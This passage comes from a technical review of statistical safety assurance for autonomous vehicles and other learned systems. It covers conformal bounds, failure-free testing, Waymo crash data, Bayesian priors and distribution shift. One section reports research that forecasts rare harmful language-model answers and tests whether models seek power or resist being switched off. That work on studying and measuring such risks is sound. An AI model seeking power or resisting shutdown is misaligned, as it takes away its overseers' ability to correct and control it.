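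Whole-run bounds also suit systems that combine several controllers. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) describes a system that switches from its normal controller to a learned safe policy when danger is near. The safe policy has no guarantee of its own, so the method uses conformal prediction twice, first to set the switching point and then to certify complete runs of the combined system. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) scores a run as zero only if it passes a safety check over its whole length. A yes-or-no score is easy to explain to a certifier but doesn't measure how close the successful runs came to failing.

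### Why no method covers exactly this fog

A passenger boarding in fog would like a limit that holds with 95% probability at the exact visibility and friction of that run. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that nobody can provide one without further assumptions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates the result. If a method guarantees coverage at every value of a continuous feature, whatever the true distribution, its intervals must have infinite expected length at almost every value.

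This is because no calibration stop had exactly today's friction reading. Engineers would normally assume that the shuttle behaves much the same at nearly equal readings, but a method that makes no assumptions can't rely on that. It has to allow for quite different behavior at exactly this reading, so its interval must include almost anything. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) notes similar impossibility results for the mean or median outcome under exact conditions.

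Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker goal of 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of cases, however the group is defined. A simple way to achieve this is to use an interval that misses only 0.5% of all cases. Even if every miss falls in one such group, that group's miss rate is at most 5%. But a 99.5% limit is much more cautious than a 95% one, and on wet roads it would move the shuttle's limit from 0.4 m to −0.6 m. Their main theorem is that no assumption-free method can do substantially better than this simple one.

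A certifier should therefore look for the hidden assumption in any guarantee that is said to hold in each situation. For example, *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) derives a safety bound by assuming that coverage holds for every fixed starting state, which ordinary conformal prediction doesn't guarantee.

### Named groups and local calibration

The impossibility result concerns conditions that never repeat exactly. Wet and dry roads do repeat, so the manufacturer can calibrate each surface separately and give each its own guarantee, but this takes more testing. Two surfaces, two light levels and five speeds make 20 groups, which need 1,180 runs at 59 per group. For all 20 bounds to hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, each group needs 117 runs, or 2,340 in total. Each guarantee is still an average over its group. Barber and colleagues also consider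 groups of similar cases, such as all stops with friction close to a given value, and find that the amount of testing needed rises with the complexity of the collection of groups.

Another approach is to divide each shortfall by its predicted size, which gives wider margins on difficult runs. Lindemann and colleagues stress that this captures some of the differences between conditions, but that the formal guarantee is still marginal, meaning it holds on average across conditions and not necessarily within each one.

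In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration*, Marques and Berenson (2024) let an algorithm choose the groups. Their method, LUCCa, starts from an approximate model of a robot's motion that predicts a normal distribution over the next state. A decision tree uses some of the calibration data to divide combinations of state and action into regions where the model's errors are of similar size. The rest of the data determine the factor by which to stretch the predicted distribution in each region. Using separate data for the two steps preserves exchangeability, so the guarantee holds within each region.

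LUCCa was tested on a simulated robot in four layouts with slippery areas, where the robot's speed and acceleration had 30% more effect than the model assumed. Over 30 runs per layout, the robot using LUCCa collided in at most 3% of runs. A planner that relied on the model's own uncertainty estimates collided in 30% of runs in the corridor layout, 80% in the L-turn and 83% in the passage. LUCCa took longer to reach the goal than the other planner did in its successful runs. In the L-turn, LUCCa averaged 363 steps, compared with 292 for the other planner.

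In general, the proof guarantees coverage only for the next time step, a twentieth of a second, although coverage also held over the longer plans that Marques and Berenson checked. The calibration data must come from the place where the robot will operate, so somebody has to drive it on the slippery areas first. The stretching factor combines the model's errors with any misjudged randomness and can't show how much of each there is.

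Geng and colleagues divide the system's states into regions for a similar reason. Camera images blur at high speed, and laser sensors pick up reflections at certain angles, so perception errors often depend more on the state than on the time. They calculate an error bound for each region and use these bounds to calculate the set of states the vehicle could reach. For a simulated car climbing a hill and a one-tenth-scale racing car, this gave much smaller sets than using bounds that varied with time.

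### When the runs come from a simulator

A manufacturer could easily produce 300 or 300,000 simulated runs, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulator. Vincent and colleagues calculate how to extend it to real runs if the simulated and real cost distributions differ by up to *α* at any point, in the harmful direction. To bound a share *τ* of real runs, the manufacturer has to bound a share *τ* + *α* of simulated ones.

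Suppose the shuttle's simulator is wrong by up to 3 percentage points. To bound 95% of real stops, the worst simulated stop must then bound 98% of simulated ones. With 59 simulated stops, the confidence that it does so is only 70%, and raising it back to 95% takes 149. If the simulator could be wrong by 5 points, no number of simulated stops would be enough. An upper bound on a failure rate also grows by *α*, so a simulator with a possible error of 3 points can never be used to show that there are fewer than 3 failures in 100.

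The manufacturer also needs real tests to justify its value of *α*. Even if 1,000 real stops matched the simulation perfectly, the DKW inequality would still allow a difference of about 4 percentage points. The worst of those 1,000 stops would bound 99.7% of future ones without a simulator. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) instead bounds the gap between simulator and reality over the whole range of states. That bound assumes a limit on how fast behaviour can change between the tested states, the kind of assumption that conformal prediction avoids.

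Simulation can still reduce the number of real tests if the manufacturer pairs the two. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a robot arm on a small number of real tasks and simulate the same tasks along with many others. Their estimate of real performance is

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired tasks

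If the robot succeeds in 80% of simulated tasks, but its success rate on the paired tasks is 6 points lower in reality than in simulation, the estimate is 74%. The confidence interval allows for uncertainty in both the simulated success rate and the gap, so it is valid however biased the simulator is. The method needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials to reach a given precision. It bounds only the average score, so a manufacturer who wanted to bound the shuttle's shortest gaps would need a different calculation. The reduction in real trials depends on the simulator predicting which tasks will go wrong. In one case reported by Badithela and colleagues, the simulator was too inaccurate for this, and the real trials alone did just as well.

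## What can be claimed about failures too rare to observe?

A certifier also has to judge failures that never occur in the tests. Suppose the shuttle braked in all 300 of its wet test stops. That record limits how often it could fail to brake, though it can't show that the shuttle always brakes.

### Three divided by the failure rate

The calculation behind the 59 wet stops also works for failures that never occur. An unbroken run of *n* independent successes rules out a failure rate of *p* or more, with 95% confidence, if a system with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of producing it:

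(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The shuttle's 300 stops therefore show only that it fails to brake less than 1% of the time. At a site with 50 wet approaches a day, a rate just under 1% would mean a failure about every other day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million stops without a failure, and a single failure would raise that to 4.7 million.

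The best-known use of this rule comes from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) describe the calculation in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of human driving in the United States. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance an automated fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Showing that it is 20% safer would take about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and the safer fleet about 43, a difference just large enough to distinguish from chance.

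The target for aircraft is much harder to demonstrate. A critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours (Levy and Perl, 2026, *Bounding the Black Box*). By the same rule, demonstrating this would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years of continuous flight. Aircraft makers instead analyse how critical each function is, trace the software back to its requirements and inspect the code. As Levy and Perl point out, these methods depend on an engineer being able to understand what they inspect, and nobody can tell whether a neural network is safe by reading its millions of weights.

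### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Driverless cars have now covered roughly the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles through March 2026, and its published total through June is 271.3 million. At that pace, nearly 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have passed 275 million in July and reached about 360 million by early December.

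RAND's figure, however, was for miles driven without a death. Waymo counts fatal and serious-injury crashes together, and says it hasn't yet driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would only just reach 95% confidence. The national rate also includes freeways, which Waymo leaves out of its comparison.

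The mileage says much more about less severe crashes, because people have many more of them.

| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's count | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Death | about 3 | not separate | unknown | unknown |

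The counts in the table follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals use the exact Poisson method that Waymo applies to its crash rates, and they treat the human rate as known exactly. Three serious crashes instead of 58 is strong evidence of a large reduction, although three events are too few to tell whether the true reduction is 86% or 98%.

Having no serious crashes in a single city can be weak evidence of a low crash rate. For example, Waymo reports "100% fewer" serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none there.

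| City | Miles driven | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Highest rate compatible with zero, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The absence of serious crashes in Los Angeles rules out a rate close to that of human drivers. In Atlanta, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of no serious crashes, so the 100% reduction there is almost no evidence by itself that the fleet is safer.

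Uncertainty about the human benchmark can matter more than chance variation in Waymo's count. People fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. It acknowledges that this share may differ between cities and is hard to put an interval around. Without any correction, the 82% reduction would fall to about 74%, well outside the interval in the table. Reassuringly, IIHS independently found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles.

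The percentage reduction in injuries varies with the kind of crash, so deaths may not fall by the same percentage as injuries. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones. The reduction in deaths therefore depends on which kinds of crash kill people, which can't be worked out from the injury total.

These miles also come from many software and hardware releases. Waymo pools them because splitting them would weaken the statistics, and it assesses each new release separately before deployment. The pooled record is good evidence about the service so far, but much weaker evidence about any one release. Fifty million miles without a death on a single release would rule out only fatality rates above 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human figure.

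### Starting from a partial belief

The 3/*p* rule doesn't use anything the assessor knew before the first trial, and it doesn't give the probability that the failure rate is below the limit. To calculate that probability, the assessor needs a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before testing. The assessor then uses Bayes' theorem to update the prior with the test results.

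When no failures have been observed, the choice of prior can determine the conclusion, though it matters little when data are plentiful. Engineers might be able to defend a single belief about the failure rate, such as 80% confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000, but few could defend a full prior distribution over failure rates. Conservative Bayesian inference, the method of Zhao and colleagues, requires only the single belief. Of all the priors that fit that belief, it uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

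Call the believed rate *ε*, the confidence in it *θ*, and the rate to be demonstrated *p*, which is higher than *ε*. If no trial fails, the worst prior has only two points:

- It puts probability *θ* on a rate of exactly *ε*, the least safe system that still fits the belief.
- It puts the remaining 1 − *θ* just above *p*, on the safest system that still misses the target, because failure-free trials are least able to expose that one.

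After *n* failure-free trials, the probability that the system meets the target is then at least

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper on the method, considers vehicles that inspect offshore rigs, where the targets are less demanding than on public roads. Suppose the goal is a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 runs, the assessor starts out 80% confident that the vehicle meets it, and the claim to be demonstrated with 95% confidence is a rate of 1 in 1,000. The odds must then rise from 4:1 to 19:1, a factor of 4.75. Each failure-free run multiplies them by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, so this takes about 1,730 runs. Without the prior, the same claim takes about 3,000.

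| Prior confidence in a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Failure-free runs needed to claim 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | none |

An assessor with less than about 56% confidence needs more runs than the classical rule requires, so the method doesn't automatically favour the manufacturer. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for road deaths. With 90% prior confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death would show that it is at least as safe as they are, but with 10% confidence it would take 476 million.

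The method becomes severe once a run fails. Suppose one run fails, and the assessor believes that no such vehicle could have a failure rate below one in a million. The worst prior now moves the 80% down to that lowest rate, because an almost perfect vehicle would be very unlikely to produce the failure. The claim then needs about 8,470 runs, compared with about 4,740 under the classical rule. The requirement is this high because the assessor said so little about rates below 1 in 10,000.

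For the same reason, no number of successful runs can support a claim of a lower failure rate than the original goal. Even a million failure-free runs would not justify a claim of 1 in 20,000, because the stated belief gives no grounds for trusting any rate below 1 in 10,000. The worst prior also depends on the measure, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior chosen for one, such as confidence that the failure rate is below a limit, will give too optimistic an answer for another, such as the expected failure rate.

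### Where the 80% could come from

A manufacturer that raised its prior confidence from 80% to 90% would halve its testing, and at 95% it wouldn't need to test at all. The certifier therefore has to examine the prior confidence as closely as the test results, and should settle it before testing starts.

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from how many of the similar systems that passed similar checks proved safe after long use. They focus mainly on simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the vehicle without using machine learning, because engineers can verify those by established methods. Failure-free simulation could add some confidence.

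The 3/*p* arithmetic applies to this history too. Suppose the shuttle has a separate emergency brake, and the manufacturer points to earlier brakes of the same kind. If only 80% of such brakes met the goal, 14 in a row would meet it 4.4% of the time, so a strict assessor might ask for a record of 14 out of 14. Showing that each of the 14 had a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 failure-free runs per brake, or 420,000 in all. An established supplier of industrial brakes may well have such a record, but a company with its first learned driving system does not. A less strict assessor could accept a shorter history, but would then rely heavily on judgement to conclude that at least 80% of such brakes meet the goal.

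A simple brake's past record can also stop being good evidence of its reliability when the software around it changes. Zhao and colleagues note that retraining the learned part changes which failures the safety subsystem has to catch. A brake that reliably stopped a shuttle for parked vans might face quite different emergencies after the shuttle's software is retrained.

Simulated crashes are another possible source of evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These results are evidence about crashes that people have, but they can't show crashes that only a machine would have, so they are weaker evidence about the overall fatality rate than the high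 percentages make them seem.

Prior beliefs make it feasible to test for moderate reliability targets, but not for the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours. Even an assessor who was 90% confident before testing that a system fails less than once in 100 billion hours would need about 755 million failure-free hours to claim that it meets the aviation target.

### A public limit and a statistical certificate

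Levy and Perl complain that laws such as the EU AI Act require risk to be acceptable without defining acceptable risk numerically. They propose certifying systems in two stages. In the first, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the disturbances, such as glare or a scratched lens, under which it must hold. In the second, a statistical tool calculates an upper limit on the system's actual failure probability, and the system passes if that limit is no higher than the authority's maximum.

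The tool needs no access to the inside of the network. For a camera system that detects pedestrians, it works as follows.

1. It takes an image that the network classifies correctly.
2. It makes many randomly disturbed copies and records the highest score that the network gives to any wrong label in each copy.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, and if they don't, it applies a mathematical transformation and checks again.
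4. From the fitted normal curve, it calculates the chance that a wrong label's score crosses a set threshold.
5. It repeats this for other images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

The first stage is the more valuable part of the proposal. How many failures a society will accept is a political decision, and publishing the figure prevents the developer from making that decision privately. It also lets anyone retest the system against the same figure. The regulation on aircraft metal divides the work in the same way.

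The second stage becomes difficult at the safety level in Levy and Perl's example, an automatic emergency brake that is allowed to fail at most once in a billion hours. They present the example as a proof of concept and report no test results from a real brake.

One difficulty is that the tool would use the normal curve to extrapolate far beyond its data. A probability of one in a billion corresponds to a point six standard deviations from the mean, while the most extreme of 1,000 samples typically lies at about 3.2. Suppose one disturbed image in 10,000 has glare exactly over the pedestrian, so that the network misses her. A sample of 1,000 images would contain no such case 90% of the time. The scores could then pass the check for normality and give a failure probability of one in a billion, when the true probability is 100,000 times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss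 a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so certify an unsafe system.

The evidence for the tool's accuracy comes from much less demanding levels. In small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, its estimates were within 1% of an exact calculation. For a language model given misspelt text, it estimated that the model handled 94.44% of variants correctly; the true figure was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small for this test, but it is 1.7 million times as large as one in a billion.

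Scores from language models often fail the normality check when the disturbance is a typing error. In such cases, Levy and Perl suggest switching to a related disturbance that does give normal scores, such as replacing words with similar ones, and marking what remains uncertified. The resulting certificate would give no assurance about inputs with typing errors.

The two stages also use different units, since the authority's limit is per hour and the tool measures failures per disturbed image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If each image had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of failure, there would be a failure about every 9,300 hours. The real rate of missed braking could be lower, because one bad image among many good ones may not matter and most images contain no pedestrian. It could also be higher, because the tool starts only from images that the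 network already classifies correctly, which leaves out every pedestrian whom the network misses without any disturbance. Converting one unit into the other would require data on how errors cluster in time and how the rest of the car responds to them.

Sample size is a further obstacle. The margin in the last step comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which for a margin *t* and 99% confidence requires

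*n* = ln 100 / (2*t*²)

With *t* at one in a billion, *n* is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take a computer about 73,000 years to process at a million images a second. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many images because it doesn't use the fact that failures are rare. Counting failures instead would require 4.6 billion independent images with no failures, which is 500 million times fewer.

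At a limit of one failure in 100 disturbed images, Hoeffding's inequality requires only about 23,000 images, and the normal curve has to be extrapolated only slightly beyond the data. The certificate is practical at that level as a measure of how well a network tolerates particular disturbances, but it does not establish a limit on deaths per hour.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

A language model may answer safely in a thousand tests and still give dangerous instructions once among the billions of queries it receives after release. Each test has only two outcomes, but each query has some probability, anywhere from 0 to 1, of producing the unwanted behaviour when the model's answer is sampled at random. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability. They measure it for each test query and use the highest values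 to forecast what would happen over a much larger number of queries.

Jones and colleagues extrapolate using extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima. They give each query a score of −ln(−ln *q*), where *q* is its elicitation probability. Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share that exceed a given score should fall linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

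Each tenfold increase in the number of queries should divide −ln *q* by the same factor, where *q* is the worst query's chance of getting a dangerous answer. Suppose *q* is typically one in a million for the worst query in 100 and one in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000. Then −ln *q* falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives 6.1 for the worst query in 10,000, which is a chance of about 0.2%, and dividing once more gives 4.1 for the worst in 100,000, a chance of about 1.7%. A developer could predict this rise even if testing produced no dangerous answers.

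Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They tested Claude models from 2024 with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

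A normal curve fitted to all the scores underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Estimates of the share of queries that would routinely elicit the behaviour were wrong by an average factor of 2,000 or more with the normal curve, and six or seven with the extreme-value method. This is direct evidence against relying on a normal curve far beyond the data, which Levy and Perl's tool requires.

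Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a developer can read directly from the model. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers and looked for a key ingredient anywhere in them. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query would get such an answer more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also tested whether different developer instructions would lead a model to seek power or resist being switched off. The average error was only 5 percentage points, but the model was answering multiple-choice questions, so the result may be a poor guide to what it would do as an agent.

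The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. That assumption would fail if attackers learned from each refusal or customers found new uses for the model. The line also depends on just ten values, and a small test set may not reach the part of the tail where the relationship is linear. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. They expect the method to work when going from 1,000 test queries to a billion, a factor of a million, but they had no way to check.

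A certifier could use these forecasts to decide where to test next, or to monitor whether a released model's worst queries are getting closer to causing a failure. The forecasts can't yet support a limit like the ones from failure-free trials. They come without intervals, which Jones and colleagues list as future work, and they underestimate the risk a third of the time, which is too often for a 95% bound.

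The shuttle's manufacturer could extrapolate in the same way from its shortest gaps to estimate how often the shuttle will touch an obstacle. This would work only for contacts that are slightly worse versions of ordinary stops with short gaps. A failure to brake at all has a different cause, such as a sensor that doesn't register the obstacle, so a curve fitted to runs in which the shuttle braked can't be used to estimate its probability.

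## What happens to the claim when operating conditions change?

Forecasts based on a model's worst queries hold only if later queries resemble the tested ones, and nearly all the guarantees in the last few sections are limited in a similar way. Distribution shift is any difference between the cases tested and the cases met in use. For the shuttle, it could take three forms. An operator may run the shuttle in a different mix of the stated conditions, with more rain for example. The shuttle may meet a condition that nobody tested, such as ice. Or the manufacturer may install new software, so the old results no longer describe the system in use.

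### The same conditions in a different mix

A move to a wetter site is the easiest change to handle, because the operator can reweight the separate wet and dry curves if both are still accurate. But a limit calibrated on pooled runs needs correcting. When half the runs are wet, 5% of gaps fall below 0.7 m, and when 80% are wet, 8% do, so a 0.7 m limit calibrated to hold for 95% of runs would hold for only 92%.

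Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, show how to correct a conformal limit for such a change. Each calibration run gets a weight:

*w*(*x*) = (share of condition *x* in use) / (share of condition *x* in the tests)

When the share of wet runs rises from 50% to 80%, the method gives each wet run a weight of 1.6 and each dry run a weight of 0.4. It then picks the shortfall that covers 95% of the total weight instead of 95% of the runs. To be conservative, it treats the coming run's shortfall as infinite.

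The proof assumes that the weights are correct, that every condition met in use also occurred in the tests, and that outcomes within each condition have not changed. For the shuttle, the last assumption means that wet roads at the new site must be like wet roads at the old one.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise. After they changed the mix of conditions, ordinary 90% intervals contained only 82.2% of outcomes on average. Coverage rose to 90.8% with the correct weights, and to 91.0% when they estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell the two sets of conditions apart. The classifier needs no outcomes from the new setting, so a site owner could log rain and friction for a few weeks before the shuttle's first run there.

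Reweighting makes the evidence thinner. A common rule of thumb gives the effective number of tests as

(Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*²

Reweighting 300 wet and 300 dry stops to represent 80% wet conditions reduces the effective sample size from 600 to 441. If only ten of the 600 stops had been wet, it would be about 16. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift*, a 2024 paper that uses the same weights to produce whole predictive distributions, notes the same loss of reliability.

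The weighted guarantee is still an average over calibration sets. In *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi (2026) calculates how many runs it takes to guarantee 95% coverage for the one set a manufacturer has. The simple correction needed about 600 runs without any shift. If some conditions are up to four times as common in use as in the tests, it needs 9,600, while a sharper bound needs 1,100.

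### Knowing what the mix is

An operator can reweight only if she knows how often each condition occurs. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, measure how well a set of test scenarios represents real use. They divide conditions into categories and calculate the total variation distance,

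*D* = ½ Σ |*π*ₖ − *θ*ₖ|

where *π*ₖ is the share of tests in category *k* and *θ*ₖ is its share of real use. A shuttle tested with half its runs wet and used with 80% wet has a distance of 0.3. Since nobody knows the real shares exactly, the method combines an initial estimate with observed counts, and gives a range for *D* that depends on how far the analyst trusts the initial estimate.

The worked example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues has 32 categories, such as an urban road at night in heavy traffic, and 1,600 scenarios that deliberately include extra bad weather and darkness. The reported distance between the scenarios and real use is only 0.001 to 0.005. This is weak evidence that the scenarios are representative, because the example appears to use the scenarios' own counts as its record of real use, which would bring the two distributions closer together. The frequencies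 and multipliers listed in the example imply a distance of about 0.1 from the initial estimate. The researchers acknowledge that test scenarios and estimates of real use often come from the same data, and leave the problem to future work.

A large distance is not in itself a fault, because testers have good reason to oversample conditions such as rain, provided that they report each condition separately or reweight the total. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps the conditions separate and adds the uncertainty about how often each occurs. Its camera-based detector found 65% of the people in the validation images, but only five out of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Combining the separate results left the overall estimate at 65%, but the measure of uncertainty was 21 times as large as in a calculation that pooled all conditions, partly because some conditions had so few cases.

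### A condition with no tests

If 2% of runs at a new site are on ice but none of the test stops were, the weight for ice is 2% divided by zero. Reweighting the wet and dry stops cannot make up for the missing ice data, because only a new kind of data can remove this uncertainty. Tibshirani and colleagues had the same problem in some of their aerofoil trials, where one classifier produced infinite weights that they had to cap.

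Distributionally robust verification offers weaker protection. It guarantees a level of performance for every distribution within a stated distance of the tested one, but doesn't predict what will happen on ice. If the total variation distance is at most *ρ*, a conformal guarantee of 1 − *α* becomes 1 − *α* − *ρ*, as *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves for its own setting. Here the distance has to cover changes in outcomes as well as in conditions. With 2% of runs on ice and nothing else changed, a 95% limit still holds for at least 93% of runs, even if every icy run ends in contact.

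To keep the full 95%, the manufacturer must state a more cautious limit, as with an imperfect simulator. The table shows how much more cautious the limit must be for wet stops, assuming the tested gaps have a mean of 2 m and a standard deviation of 1 m.

| Largest shift allowed for | Share of tested stops that must meet the limit | Limit on the gap | Fewest stops needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
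| None | 95% | 0.4 m | 59 |
| 0.01 | 96% | 0.2 m | 74 |
| 0.02 | 97% | 0.1 m | 99 |
| 0.03 | 98% | −0.1 m | 149 |
| 0.04 | 99% | −0.3 m | 299 |
| 0.05 | 100% | none | no number is enough |

Total variation treats a small change in friction and a total brake failure alike, since it counts only how much probability moves. The Wasserstein distance also counts how far it moves. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) gives the resulting limit on an average loss:

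worst average loss ≤ tested average loss + *ρL*

Here *ρ* is the Wasserstein distance, and *L* is the most the loss can change per unit of change in conditions. In the friction example, the mean gap shrinks by 0.8 m for each standard deviation that friction falls. If the Wasserstein distance between friction at a new site and the tested friction is at most half a standard deviation, the mean gap is at least 1.6 m. This result depends on *L* holding outside the tested range, so it would fail if the wheels locked on ice.

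*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a Wasserstein allowance to decide when a vehicle should switch to a backup controller; its examples include a racing car and a fighter jet. *When Environments Shift* (2026) widens conformal limits for planning in a similar way.

Someone still has to choose the size of the allowance. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compares several methods on corrupted photographs. Ordinary conformal prediction lost its coverage, while the best robust method kept its guarantee under mild to moderate corruption. Every method got worse under heavier corruption, because a fixed allowance was eventually too small and a larger one enlarged the sets of candidate labels.

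*Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks* (Dutta, Caprio and colleagues, 2023) uses a different family of distributions, in which a stated fraction of a robot's starting states may follow any distribution and the rest must follow a known mixture. On ten simulated robots with shifted starting states, the paper's intervals contained 99% to 100% of outcomes, compared with 91% to 100% for ordinary conformal prediction with a 95% target.

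The robust method's effect on interval width varied greatly. Its interval was 262 units wide instead of 143 for a humanoid robot standing up, 35 times as wide for a simple pendulum, and slightly narrower for a hopping robot. Ordinary conformal prediction had covered 93% to 97% even without a shift, so this shift was probably too mild to test either method severely.

### How much is a safe winter worth in summer?

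Sometimes the new conditions are related to the old ones, and there is reason to think they are no harder. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a vehicle that has driven safely in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which adopts the least favourable prior that fits the assessor's beliefs. In their example, the assessor has three:

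- 80% confidence that the winter failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios
- 80% confidence that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000
- 90% confidence that the summer rate is no higher than the winter rate

Weather and traffic records can support the third belief. In the example, 14% of winter scenarios are adverse, compared with 9% in summer. Getting from those percentages to 90% confidence still requires judgement, because summer may bring dangers that the list of adverse scenarios omits.

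The vehicle has to show a summer failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios and none in winter, the reported confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%. In the study, 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

The benefit levels off because winter driving can't test the third belief. Before any driving, the least favourable prior gives a 20% chance that the summer rate is above the target. In half of that 20%, winter is at least as dangerous as summer, so a long safe winter makes this half much less likely. In the other half, summer is worse than winter, and the assessor would expect a perfect winter record, so only summer driving can make this half less likely.

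The reported percentages look too high, although the reported number of winter scenarios equivalent to one summer scenario is roughly right. The formula for a single set of conditions gives 82.7% for 200 summer scenarios, not 84.4%. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios raises this to 84.7% under a prior that satisfies all three beliefs, about the same gain as adding 160 summer scenarios. By either figure, an assessor who wanted 95% confidence would still need nearly 1,600 summer scenarios, compared with 1,730 without the winter ones.

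The method also works in only one direction. A shuttle maker could use stops on wet roads to support a claim about dry roads, but not the reverse, because it could not honestly state 90% confidence that wet roads are no worse than dry ones.

### A new version of the system

A software update can change the curve for every condition at once, so reweighting the old stops isn't enough. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the vehicle fixed and leave updates to future work. They note that regulators already compare new systems with old ones, for example under the US Food and Drug Administration's test of "substantial equivalence", but that such rules don't specify how much the old evidence should count.

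The winter example suggests a limit on what an old version's record can show about a new one. If engineers are 90% confident that the new version is no worse, tests of the new version can reduce the remaining 10% doubt, but the old version's record can't.

Some of those tests can be run during ordinary service. Herd and colleagues describe running a component in shadow mode, where it processes real sensor data but has no control over the vehicle. Shadow mode could show whether the shuttle's new software detects the same obstacles as the old, but it could not measure the new stopping gap because the old software would still control the brakes.

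### The monitor makes mistakes too

A claim limited to stated conditions protects people only if someone or something notices when the system leaves those conditions. Levy and Perl propose a monitor that triggers a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop, whenever conditions fall outside those the certificate covers.

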